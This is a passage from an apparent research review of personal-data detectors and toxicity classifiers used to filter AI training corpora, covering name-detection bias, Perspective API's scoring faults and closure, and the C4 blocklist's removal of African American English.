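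Results for Black names also depended on the source. In the first mortgage set, Amazon's and Google's tools missed Black and White names about equally often, but that set had only 20 Black names. The New York set had 226, and all three tools missed them more often than White names, although only Google's gap was significant. Google's tool missed 62.8% of Black girls' names and 25.2% of White boys' names. An auditor who used only one list of names could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about any of these tools.

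Some of the errors came from short names and names with other meanings. In the mortgage data, nearly all the Asian and Pacific Islander names that the tools missed most often had two letters, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Across all groups, the tools missed 42% of given names that are also ordinary words or places, and 24% of other names. But in nearly every comparison of names of the same length, they still missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White or Hispanic ones. They also missed "Blessing", a mostly Black name, far more often than "Joy", which the records linked to Asian and Pacific Islander families.

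These rates are probably too high for text that gives full names. The tools missed only 7% to 13% of the names of members of Congress, the only source that included surnames. Forum posts and chats often use first names alone, so the higher rates may be more realistic there. All three tools may have changed since 2022.

### Sensitive details

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. A language model wrote 13,427 records about invented people, and the researchers ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. They sorted the types of information into three tiers of sensitivity. The top tier covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, health and date of birth. Names and passport numbers are in the middle tier, and details such as city and job title are in the lowest.

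The table gives each detector's F1 score and its recall, which is the share of items it found.

| Detector | F1, all types | Recall, most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items and 23% of the least sensitive. It relies partly on patterns, and a phrase such as "allergy to penicillin" has no fixed pattern. The other four detectors did best on the most sensitive tier. Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state sensitive facts unusually plainly, as in "Religion: Catholic", which would especially help language models. They add that much of the Privacy Filter's recall in this tier came from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and that it still had difficulty detecting religion.

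The test also counts some text that is already masked, such as "[NAME]", as personal information. Presidio found only 7% of the items in this category, which also includes garbled text like that produced by scanning. Of the two, only the garbled text could expose someone if a detector missed it.

Two people checked 510 of the labelled items. They agreed on the sensitivity tier 90.5% of the time, but their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

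κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With these figures, pₑ is about 87%. Chance agreement is this high only when nearly all the answers are the same, so the checkers probably accepted the tier already assigned in most cases. If both rejected tiers equally often, each rejected about 35 of the 510, and only about 10 of those were the same items.

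The checkers therefore identified personal information much more consistently than they identified wrong sensitivity ratings. Kappa is unstable when so few answers differ, so 0.25 does not prove that people cannot agree on sensitivity. But three language models that graded the records also gave their lowest marks to the tiers. Contextual integrity suggests that this is because the written rules base sensitivity mainly on the type of information, which is only one of the five features of a flow. A date of birth may be sensitive in a leaked bank record and harmless in a birthday message. More careful labelling could make the tiers more consistent but would not supply the missing features.

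The disagreement hardly affects the comparison between Presidio and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Moving a few dozen items between tiers would not close a gap of 70 percentage points, and Presidio did poorly in every tier.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, uses a list of categories but also takes some account of context. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe eight categories, six of which apply only to private details. For example, a private person's phone number counts, but a company's generally does not. Their suggested uses for the filter include preparing text for training models.

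Scores for OpenAI's personal data filter, which the company advertises as having "frontier personal data detection capability", depend heavily on the test. The filter's F1 score was 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of generated text, but 0.51 on the test by Vats and colleagues and 0.545 on SPY, a set of invented legal and medical questions. *RedactionBench* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 on a related measure.

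The filter's SPY score is low partly because SPY counts only the details of the person asking the question as private, so masking anyone else's lowers the score. After OpenAI's team trained the filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its score rose to 0.962. Some of that gain was a real improvement, because the filter also learned to recognize SPY's unusual account numbers. But the original filter might protect a witness named in a legal question better than the higher-scoring version.

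*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) shows how much the lists differ. It merges ten public datasets with more than 80 kinds of label into one test with 48 types. Eye colour, height and age ended up under "person". Figures from company accounts, such as revenue and assets, made up 29.1% of all labelled items, although they are not personal information. Eight detectors all scored below 0.14. About a quarter of the items in the test sample were company figures, so a detector that correctly ignored them lost marks.

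de Bourcy and colleagues state the filter's limits clearly. It does not guarantee anonymity, and its users cannot change its definition of private information without training it again. It may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and it is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data. The published tests include results by language, with recall ranging from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa in one test, but none by ethnic group. They therefore do not show whether the filter has gaps like those that Mansfield's team found.

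The filter also relies on surrounding text. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before them, but 32% when they stood alone. A number at the bottom of a forum post often has no such introduction.

### One written definition

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) of Cisco tried to remove the differences between lists. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier, such as phone, passport and credit card numbers. They then had GPT-5 Mini relabel 77 public datasets according to these definitions and trained a small detector on the resulting 1.12 million examples.

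Relabelling two test sets in the same way showed that some of the original labels had been applied loosely. In one set, "YV9022888" was labelled as a passport number in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which doesn't mention a passport. In each of five categories in that set, between 59% and 86% of the examples lost their labels under the new definitions. In the other set, relabelling added labels for many IP addresses inside web addresses.

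These changes greatly affected measured recall. For the same output, the new detector's recall on American Social Security numbers was 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the old ones. A difference in recall between two tests may therefore reflect how each test defines private information more than how well the detectors work.

The new labels are not always right either. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed, and the models agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases, respectively.

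The detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the old ones. The result under the old labels is better evidence because GPT-5 Mini produced the new labels for both training and testing, so a test against them could miss mistakes the detector learned from GPT-5 Mini. The result under the old labels is still not fully independent of GPT-5 Mini, because the researchers set every detector's threshold using ordinary conversations that GPT-5 Mini had labelled.

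Even with a single definition, the detector worked better in some languages than in others. Of the credit card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels included, it found 97% to 100% in six European languages but only 65% in both Hindi and Telugu. A competing detector from NVIDIA did worse in both Indian languages.

Hsu and Berlin also narrowed the task. Their 12 types exclude names and home addresses, and the detector deliberately flags business phone numbers, leaving users to decide which ones matter. The detector therefore measures whether certain identifiers are present, which is more clearly defined than privacy but covers much less.

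### What patterns find and models repeat

Language models are usually too slow to search a whole pretraining corpus, so developers rely on pattern matching. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote improved patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers. They ran the patterns on the Pile and checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many were real.

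| Type | Matches | Estimated real items | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

Email addresses are easy to match because few other strings look like them, but many ten-digit numbers look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, a limit that often appears in computer code, begins with the area code for Dallas. These patterns were still much better than the leading earlier set, whose phone matches were almost all false. The researchers checked only matches, so they do not know how many real items the patterns missed. The phone patterns were not designed to find numbers outside North America.

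To see what a model retains, the researchers took 483 real items from the Pile and tested Pythia models, which had trained on that dataset. They gave each model up to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) that came before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model repeated about 20% of email addresses but less than 5% of phone numbers.

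This test gives the model the text that came before the item, which most strangers would not have. A model might also guess some email addresses from a name and an employer mentioned just before. Even so, the results show that a model can output some of the details a filter misses. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering training data much more aggressively.

### An audit of CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a corpus of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its makers had tried to clean it by using software to find and blur faces. The auditors searched a random 0.1% of the corpus for likely private details using Presidio and keywords, then checked the results by hand because Presidio often flagged random strings as identity or account numbers.

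They found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and Social Security numbers. They confirmed that 168 images were job applications from people with a public presence online, such as a LinkedIn profile. From these, they estimated that the full corpus contained between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The face-detection software had missed an estimated 100 million or more faces.

Many of these details were already public, but Hong and colleagues use contextual integrity to argue that this does not make it acceptable to use them. One caption named a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given a news site the photo and an interview, which is not the same as agreeing to their use in training a model. Some job applicants had included their children's birth dates in their applications.

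Privacy laws differ in how they treat public information. California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no such general exemption. Hong and colleagues argue that collecting scattered details can itself reduce privacy, because information that is hard to find has some protection. An identifier detector cannot measure this loss, since each detail looks the same before and after collection.

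### The cost of masking too much

More aggressive filtering would hide more private details, but it would also damage more harmless text. Masking every match for an ordinary phone number in the Pile would hide about 280,000 real numbers and nearly a million other strings. The training data would then contain fewer of the part numbers, constants and measurements that make technical text useful.

A filter that masked every name would hide Denise Carter's, but it would also make it harder for a model to learn who held an office or wrote a book. Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 items in their sample that mentioned celebrities, most often Donald Trump. Sparing public figures requires a way to identify them, which is difficult in cases like that of the student in the news story. The Privacy Filter's makers acknowledge that it sometimes masks public figures or organisations when the context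 is unclear.

A lower threshold could protect more people called "My", "In" or "Do", but the tool might then also mask some ordinary uses of those words. Mansfield and colleagues did not report false positives, and their test sentences were not designed to measure them.

Reducing excessive masking does not always mean leaving more private information exposed. *RedacBench* (2026) compared automated methods with hand editing by the team that made the test, who tried to remove as much sensitive content and keep as much of the rest as possible. The hand edits did substantially better than every automated method tested, which suggests that better judgement could reduce both errors, although billions of pages can't be edited by hand.

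The hardest cases are details that are both sensitive and central to what someone is saying. "So good to see other queer families there" implies that the writer's own family is queer. A privacy filter that removed every mention of sexual orientation would delete the comment, as a blocklist might.

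## Perspective API in use, 2017 to 2026

Most of the faults in toxicity measurement described so far have appeared in one tool, Perspective API. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 to help publishers and platforms manage online comments. An API is a service that other programs can call over the internet. A program sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and separate scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw plans to close it on 31 December 2026.

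*Bye Bye Perspective API*, by David Hartmann and nine colleagues, identifies 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 criticised it.

### Why researchers chose it

Perspective was free, took about a tenth of a second per text and covered 18 languages. It accepted unprepared text and returned a single number. It had grown out of a project with Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so two well-known institutions backed it. Demand was also high in 2017, when Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content.

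Researchers later used Perspective because others already had. RealToxicityPrompts, the standard test of whether language models produce toxic text, relied on it, as did HELM, a large Stanford benchmark that compares models on many tasks. Comparing a new model with older ones on these tests required scores from the same tool. Hartmann's team argues that this, more than proof of its accuracy, made Perspective the standard.

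### From the definition to the score

Under Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, which is the one commonly used, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Under the instructions to labellers, either condition was enough. If 10% of comments are rude, 10% are likely to drive people away and 6% are both, the public definition covers 6% of comments and the instructions cover 14%. A labeller who found the "damn" in the reply "She be killing it every damn time" rude could therefore mark it as toxic without believing that it would drive anyone away.

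The second condition is also a doubtful description of what toxic comments do. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the same comment repels some readers and holds the attention of others, which a single score for the text cannot show. The result does not quite refute Jigsaw's definition, because someone can leave one argument and stay on the site.

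Perspective receives no information about who wrote a comment, whom it addresses or what came before it. According to a study of a cybercrime forum that Hartmann's team cites, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that the published documentation omits. Most comments fit within this limit, but most web pages are longer. If a developer submitted the whole street-party page, Denise Carter's announcement could use up most of the 501 characters, and Perspective might not score the remark about "those families".

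The number itself is easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised the scores to a sample in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on the ordinary web. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability for that sample. For a corpus in which a share p of pages is toxic, and whose toxic and harmless pages otherwise resemble the sample's, the odds that a page is toxic are

s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

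If 1% of pages are toxic, a page with a score of 0.7 has about a 2% chance of being toxic, and a page needs a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance. But many researchers used 0.5 or 0.7 as the threshold for toxic text, often without reporting which. A developer can still use the scores to rank pages, but has to check a sample by hand to find out what share of the pages above a threshold are toxic in a particular corpus.

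### What the audits found

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange. According to research in linguistics, these insults help them cope with hostility.

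The ranking alone does not prove that Perspective was wrong, because white nationalists can express their views politely, and a measure of rude wording would give polite tweets low scores. The researchers' reading of the tweets is better evidence, because they found words that are usually offensive but had a different meaning in these exchanges. Teasing that drives nobody away is not toxic under Jigsaw's definition.

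Other errors depend on where the writer lives. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of sentences relevant to India, all in English except for particular words.

| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for "people" | 0.36 |
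| A complaint about "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A sentence with an abusive Hindi word | 0.10 | The same sentence with the English equivalent | 0.97 |

The first two pairs show harmless identity words raising the score, and the last two show abuse that Perspective missed. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the prayer and keep the Hindi insult.

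Beyond these single examples, the team developed a way to find such words without listing them in advance. It took 73 million tweets from seven countries and looked for words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. It then put the nouns into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and grouped them by how they changed the scores. In each country, 25 people rated words for offensiveness. Their ratings revealed a difference between India and Nigeria that the scores alone would not have shown. In India, the group that included "muslim" and "feminist" raised scores, although raters found its words no more offensive than those in a group that hardly affected scores. Nigerian raters did find the score-raising words more offensive, so the higher scores there may have been partly justified.

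*Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual corpus would therefore remove too much German text, and a researcher comparing countries could mistake the tool's bias for a real difference in toxicity.

Perspective did especially badly when researchers used it to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann's team reports a test by Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin, who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with people's judgements of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A high F1 is harder to reach when what is being detected is rare. For example, if 5% of tweets are uncivil, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has an F1 of 0.34. But about three-quarters of its flags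 would be wrong, so a researcher could not use them to count uncivil tweets.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of civility in a month of three American news programmes. The raters saw clear differences between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. Perspective, which Jigsaw had trained on online comments, gave noisy scores to the civil and borderline speech that makes up much of the news.

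Jigsaw released a new model in 2022. Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins tested it in *Critical Perspectives* on sentences chosen to expose weaknesses and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. Such a test cannot measure the error rate on ordinary text, but it shows that serious gaps remained after retraining.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly, so each audit applies to the version running at the time. Users could not choose a version or look up what had changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

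*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, originally selected so that 25,000 fell in each quarter of Perspective's scale. When the sentences were rescored in February 2023, only 5,228 fell in the top quarter.

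Among the prompts alone, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The team describes this as a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its totals, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the changed labels are a failure of test-retest reliability, because the sentences were the same. Jigsaw may have corrected many false positives, but without human judgements of the same sentences nobody can tell how many, or which version was more accurate.

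The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM had existed for about six months and covered 37 models, which its developers had scored at different times. Rescoring changed the share of answers rated toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24, with the least toxic model ranked first. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. Its text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed the same, because other models overtook it. Apart from text-curie-001, no model moved more than five places, and the least toxic models hardly moved. Someone choosing from the top of the list would have made much the same choice, but small differences lower down meant little.

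Mixing versions of Perspective caused a less obvious error. Researchers normally report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most kept the old labels for the prompts while scoring new answers with the current version. Many of the prompts labelled toxic were mild by the newer standard, so models seemed to handle toxic prompts better than they would have if researchers had rescored the prompts too.

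Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their models' answers with the date of scoring, and rescore old answers before comparing them with new ones. They also advised benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and score it each time they add a model, because any change in its scores would mean the older results were out of date.

### Labelling, filtering and grading with one tool

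Each new use of Perspective was reasonable by itself. Researchers who needed thousands of labelled texts could get the labels from Perspective for free instead of paying people. Model developers needed to filter their corpora, and teams at Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to do so. Evaluators then needed to score the finished models with a measure that others would recognise. The same tool could therefore be used to label texts, filter a model's training data and assess whether the model was safe.

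Comparisons of Perspective with other detectors were less independent than they looked, because many of the test sets used Jigsaw's labelling scheme or one derived from it.

A recent experiment shows how the parts fit together. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* tested DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic words as it writes. The method uses two helper models. One, the expert, has trained on comments from a Jigsaw dataset with non-toxic labels, and the other, the anti-expert, has trained on comments labelled toxic. For each possible next word, the method calculates

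log P = log P(base) + α × [log P(expert) − log P(anti-expert)]

and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers set α, the strength of the steering, to 1.5. If the anti-expert gives a word four times the probability that the expert does, the word's weight falls to an eighth of what it was.

The researchers then used Perspective to grade the output, counting any text below 0.5 as safe. Without steering, about 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. With steering, every continuation on RealToxicityPrompts counted as safe, as did 98.5% of those on prompts from *ToxiGen*, the collection of hostile but mostly polite text.

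Steering probably did remove a lot of abuse. But if Jigsaw's labellers had often marked a harmless AAE phrase as toxic, the anti-expert would use that phrase more than the expert, and the method would suppress it. Perspective would then rate the result as less toxic if it had learned the same mistake. The scores would not show this error, or the opposite one in the 98.5% figure, which arises because a grader that misses implicit hate counts it as safe.

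Hartmann's team concludes that this circularity amplified Perspective's errors. The logic is sound, but the team bases the claim on its review of published work and has not measured the size of the effect. The 29 papers on filtering also do not show how many commercial corpora were filtered with Perspective, because most companies do not disclose their filters.

### The case for Perspective

Jigsaw was more open about its tool than most companies are. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and large sets of labelled comments. Its own researchers published evidence that early versions were biased against identity words, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Two of the researchers behind the Indian examples worked at Google Research. Outsiders deserve some of the credit, since the AI Incident Database's *Google Perspective API* page lists a February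 2017 incident involving high scores for text about women and minority groups.

This openness makes Perspective look worse than closed competitors whose faults nobody can document. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers not to treat the amount of criticism of Perspective as evidence that other tools were better.

Perspective's performance was also good by the standards of the field. Hartmann's team cites a test on tweets representing one day on Twitter, in which Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still very poorly. But *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) introduced an open detector that outperformed Perspective on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw's researchers had helped to create. That result is notable because Civil Comments uses the kind of comment and label that Jigsaw specialised in, but the result on ordinary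 tweets is more relevant to someone filtering the web.

The strongest defence of Perspective is that it was designed for comment sections, which can use its scores to decide which posts a human moderator reads first. If Perspective wrongly gives a drag queen's joke a high score, the moderator can read the joke and leave it up, whereas a corpus filter deletes it without anyone reading it. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in moderation and damaging in filtering, which is why Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as specific to a use. But Jigsaw encouraged researchers to adopt the tool, so it shares responsibility for how they used it.

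### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Jigsaw is closing Perspective API because AI has advanced, there is less demand for a standalone tool like it, and Jigsaw is turning to other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have advised users of its Perspective plugin to switch.

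Forums can switch to another moderation tool, but researchers will be unable to repeat their measurements. They will no longer be able to rescore old text with the current version of Perspective, as Pozzobon's team proposed. Researchers publishing a study next year will also be unable to get Perspective scores for new text, so they cannot compare a new model with older ones on the same scale.

To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and published the results. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck and almost two million texts from Civil Comments. Researchers can use it to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts, or to look for further biases. The scores reflect only the 2026 service, whereas most published findings relied on earlier versions. Perspective does not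 reveal which version produced a score, so the team recorded the time of each request. To protect the people who wrote the posts, the archive contains scores and identifiers but no text. Researchers therefore have to obtain each original dataset, and some posts may no longer be available.

The team has also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Without details of the labelling, researchers can measure how much more often Perspective flags AAE than other English, but cannot tell whether the labellers, their instructions or the comments they saw caused the difference.

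### What a successor would need

*Bye Bye Perspective API* proposes ten requirements for a replacement, the first five technical and the rest about governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | A stated construct, with the conditions under which the measure applies |
| Contextuality | Use of information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
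| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no company controls, separate from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with the affected communities, with a record of their disagreements |
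| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published corrections |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that the tool survives if one leaves |

The requirements respond to Perspective's failures, and nobody has yet built a tool to test them. Contextuality would be the hardest to meet in a corpus filter, because a stored page seldom shows who wrote it. The team proposes that the tool report missing context instead of scoring the text as if context did not matter. The wording of "So good to see other queer families there" gives a strong hint about the speaker. For a bare slur, a tool that did this might return no verdict, and the developer would still have to decide whether to keep the page.

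Collecting more context about speakers, targets and labellers also creates a privacy problem, because the tool then stores more personal data about groups who already face abuse.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing replacement meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name. A researcher who moved from Perspective to this service would still depend on a single company.

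Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more promising because their users can supply a written definition and keep a copy of the model. But the definition then depends on who writes the prompt, and researchers often don't record prompts carefully. A developer can solve that problem fairly easily by publishing the prompt and the exact model version. Showing that the model applies the definition correctly takes more work, and the tests in eleven languages suggest that developers would have to repeat that work for each language.

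Some researchers have already replaced Perspective with a general language model. The revised version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3 (most uncivil). It gives the full prompt, the model version and the date of the run, 23 May 2026. The prompt defines incivility and tells the model to ignore whether a claim is true, so readers can see and dispute the definition, which they could not do with a Perspective score. But GPT-4.1 received no information about the politician, party or country, and OpenAI owns its weights. If OpenAI withdraws that version, other researchers will not be able to repeat the measurement.

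An independent tool would avoid this, but it would need long-term funding. Language changes, so the maintainers would have to retest the tool for as long as people used it, and research grants usually end sooner. Hartmann's team suggests that three academic associations set up a permanent group with its own funding, but doesn't estimate the cost. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, is a precedent for moving such a tool out of a company. It began at Meta and passed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

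## Audits of what filters remove from training corpora

Auditors can measure a filter's effect on a corpus without knowing how the filter works if they have the text from before and after filtering. C4, which comes from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, is one of the few widely used web corpora that allow this comparison. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published copies of C4 with and without blocklist filtering.

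### The C4 blocklist

C4's filter removed every page that contained even one word from a blocklist originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs, among them the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the documents that were kept averaged about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist removes long pages more often, regardless of their topic.

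Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, science, law, religion and infant care.

To compare dialects, the team used the program that researchers had applied to tweets in 2019 and labeled each document with its most likely variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English (AAE), 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the filtered corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in AAE.

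These are removal rates, not false positive rates, because nobody checked how many of the AAE documents were harmful. Still, the blocklist's false positive rate is higher for AAE than for white-aligned English unless at least 38% of the AAE documents were harmful. That share is implausible for ordinary conversation, though less so for song lyrics, which the program often labels as AAE.

The team published no removal rates for mentions of sexual orientation. It used pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

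PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

PMI is positive when a word and removal occur together more often than if they were unrelated. Of 22 groups of identity words, those for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the strongest link with removal. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual, so most of these removals were of the kind the list's users wanted. Several of the mistakes involved pages about same-sex relationships. Since "sex" is on the list, the phrase "same-sex marriage" may be enough to remove a page.

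### How much African American English remains

In *Data Caricatures*, Nicholas Deas and colleagues searched 12 public corpora for AAE. Among the general corpora, AAE's share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. The team treated that corpus as a baseline because its developers did not aim for everyday language. In C4, the blocklist reduced the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a removal rate of 37%, which is close to the earlier 42%.

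Fewer than two in a thousand documents in RedPajama-v2 are in AAE, even though the corpus has had little filtering, so most of the scarcity arises before any filter runs. Deas's team points out that transcripts of natural conversation in AAE are rare online, so a developer's choice of sources may matter more than their choice of filter.

Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the C4 documents. Of the texts in filtered C4 that they thought contained AAE, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a person. The rest included social media posts by companies and forum comments that exaggerated the dialect, so a model that learns AAE from such text learns partly from imitations.

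The readers also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in filtered C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less reliable. Agreement beyond chance was 0.62 on whether the writer was a native speaker, but 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes, which is no better than guessing. Both rates were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some of the text it was meant to.

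### What the dialect classifier detects

The counts are flawed because the same readers could identify no AAE in many of the documents that the program had selected as AAE. The program performed worst where its confidence was highest.

| Program's probability of AAE | C4 documents | Share in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
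| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the wrongly selected documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The program was trained on tweets, where such names may well be a sign of AAE. A list containing only these words gives it stronger evidence of AAE than a real conversation, where most words are common to every variety of English. This is a failure of discriminant validity, since the program partly measures interest in hip hop.

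When each row of the table is weighted by its number of documents, the readers confirmed about 42% of the selections. If that rate held for the whole count, AAE would make up about 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.08%. But the table covers only about 60,000 documents. Most of the 280,604 in the full count apparently had a probability below 50%, and the readers checked none of those.

The researchers also did not look for AAE among the documents the program had rejected. If one in a thousand of those contained some, C4 would have about 365,000 more AAE documents, more than doubling the count. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than the published one. The counts are good evidence that AAE is rare in these corpora, but they don't establish exactly how rare, and small differences between corpora mean little.

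The removal rate for C4 is better supported. The readers found AAE more often in the documents the blocklist removed than in those it kept, so the blocklist probably removed more than 37% of the genuine AAE documents that the program had found.

The measurement problem casts the most doubt on another result in *Data Caricatures*, that 13 of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters are more likely to remove AAE than white mainstream English. The test used documents from RedPajama-v2 that the program had assigned to either variety with a probability of at least 80%. In C4, the readers had found AAE in only about 30% of documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents were something else, such as lists of search terms, which a quality filter should score low. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter, and the test compared average scores, not the number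 of documents each filter would remove.

A second experiment used recorded conversations and rap lyrics as well as tweets, so it did not rely on the program for some of its texts. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, but the team had no matching texts in mainstream English, so the result does not show that filters penalise dialect. Tests that use the same message in two dialects are better evidence of a penalty.

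### Named women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the people a text mentions rather than its writer's dialect. Their survey of 55 technical reports identified eight approaches to removing harmful text, and they tested seven filters that they could run themselves. They took five samples of about 103,000 web documents each, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

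| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
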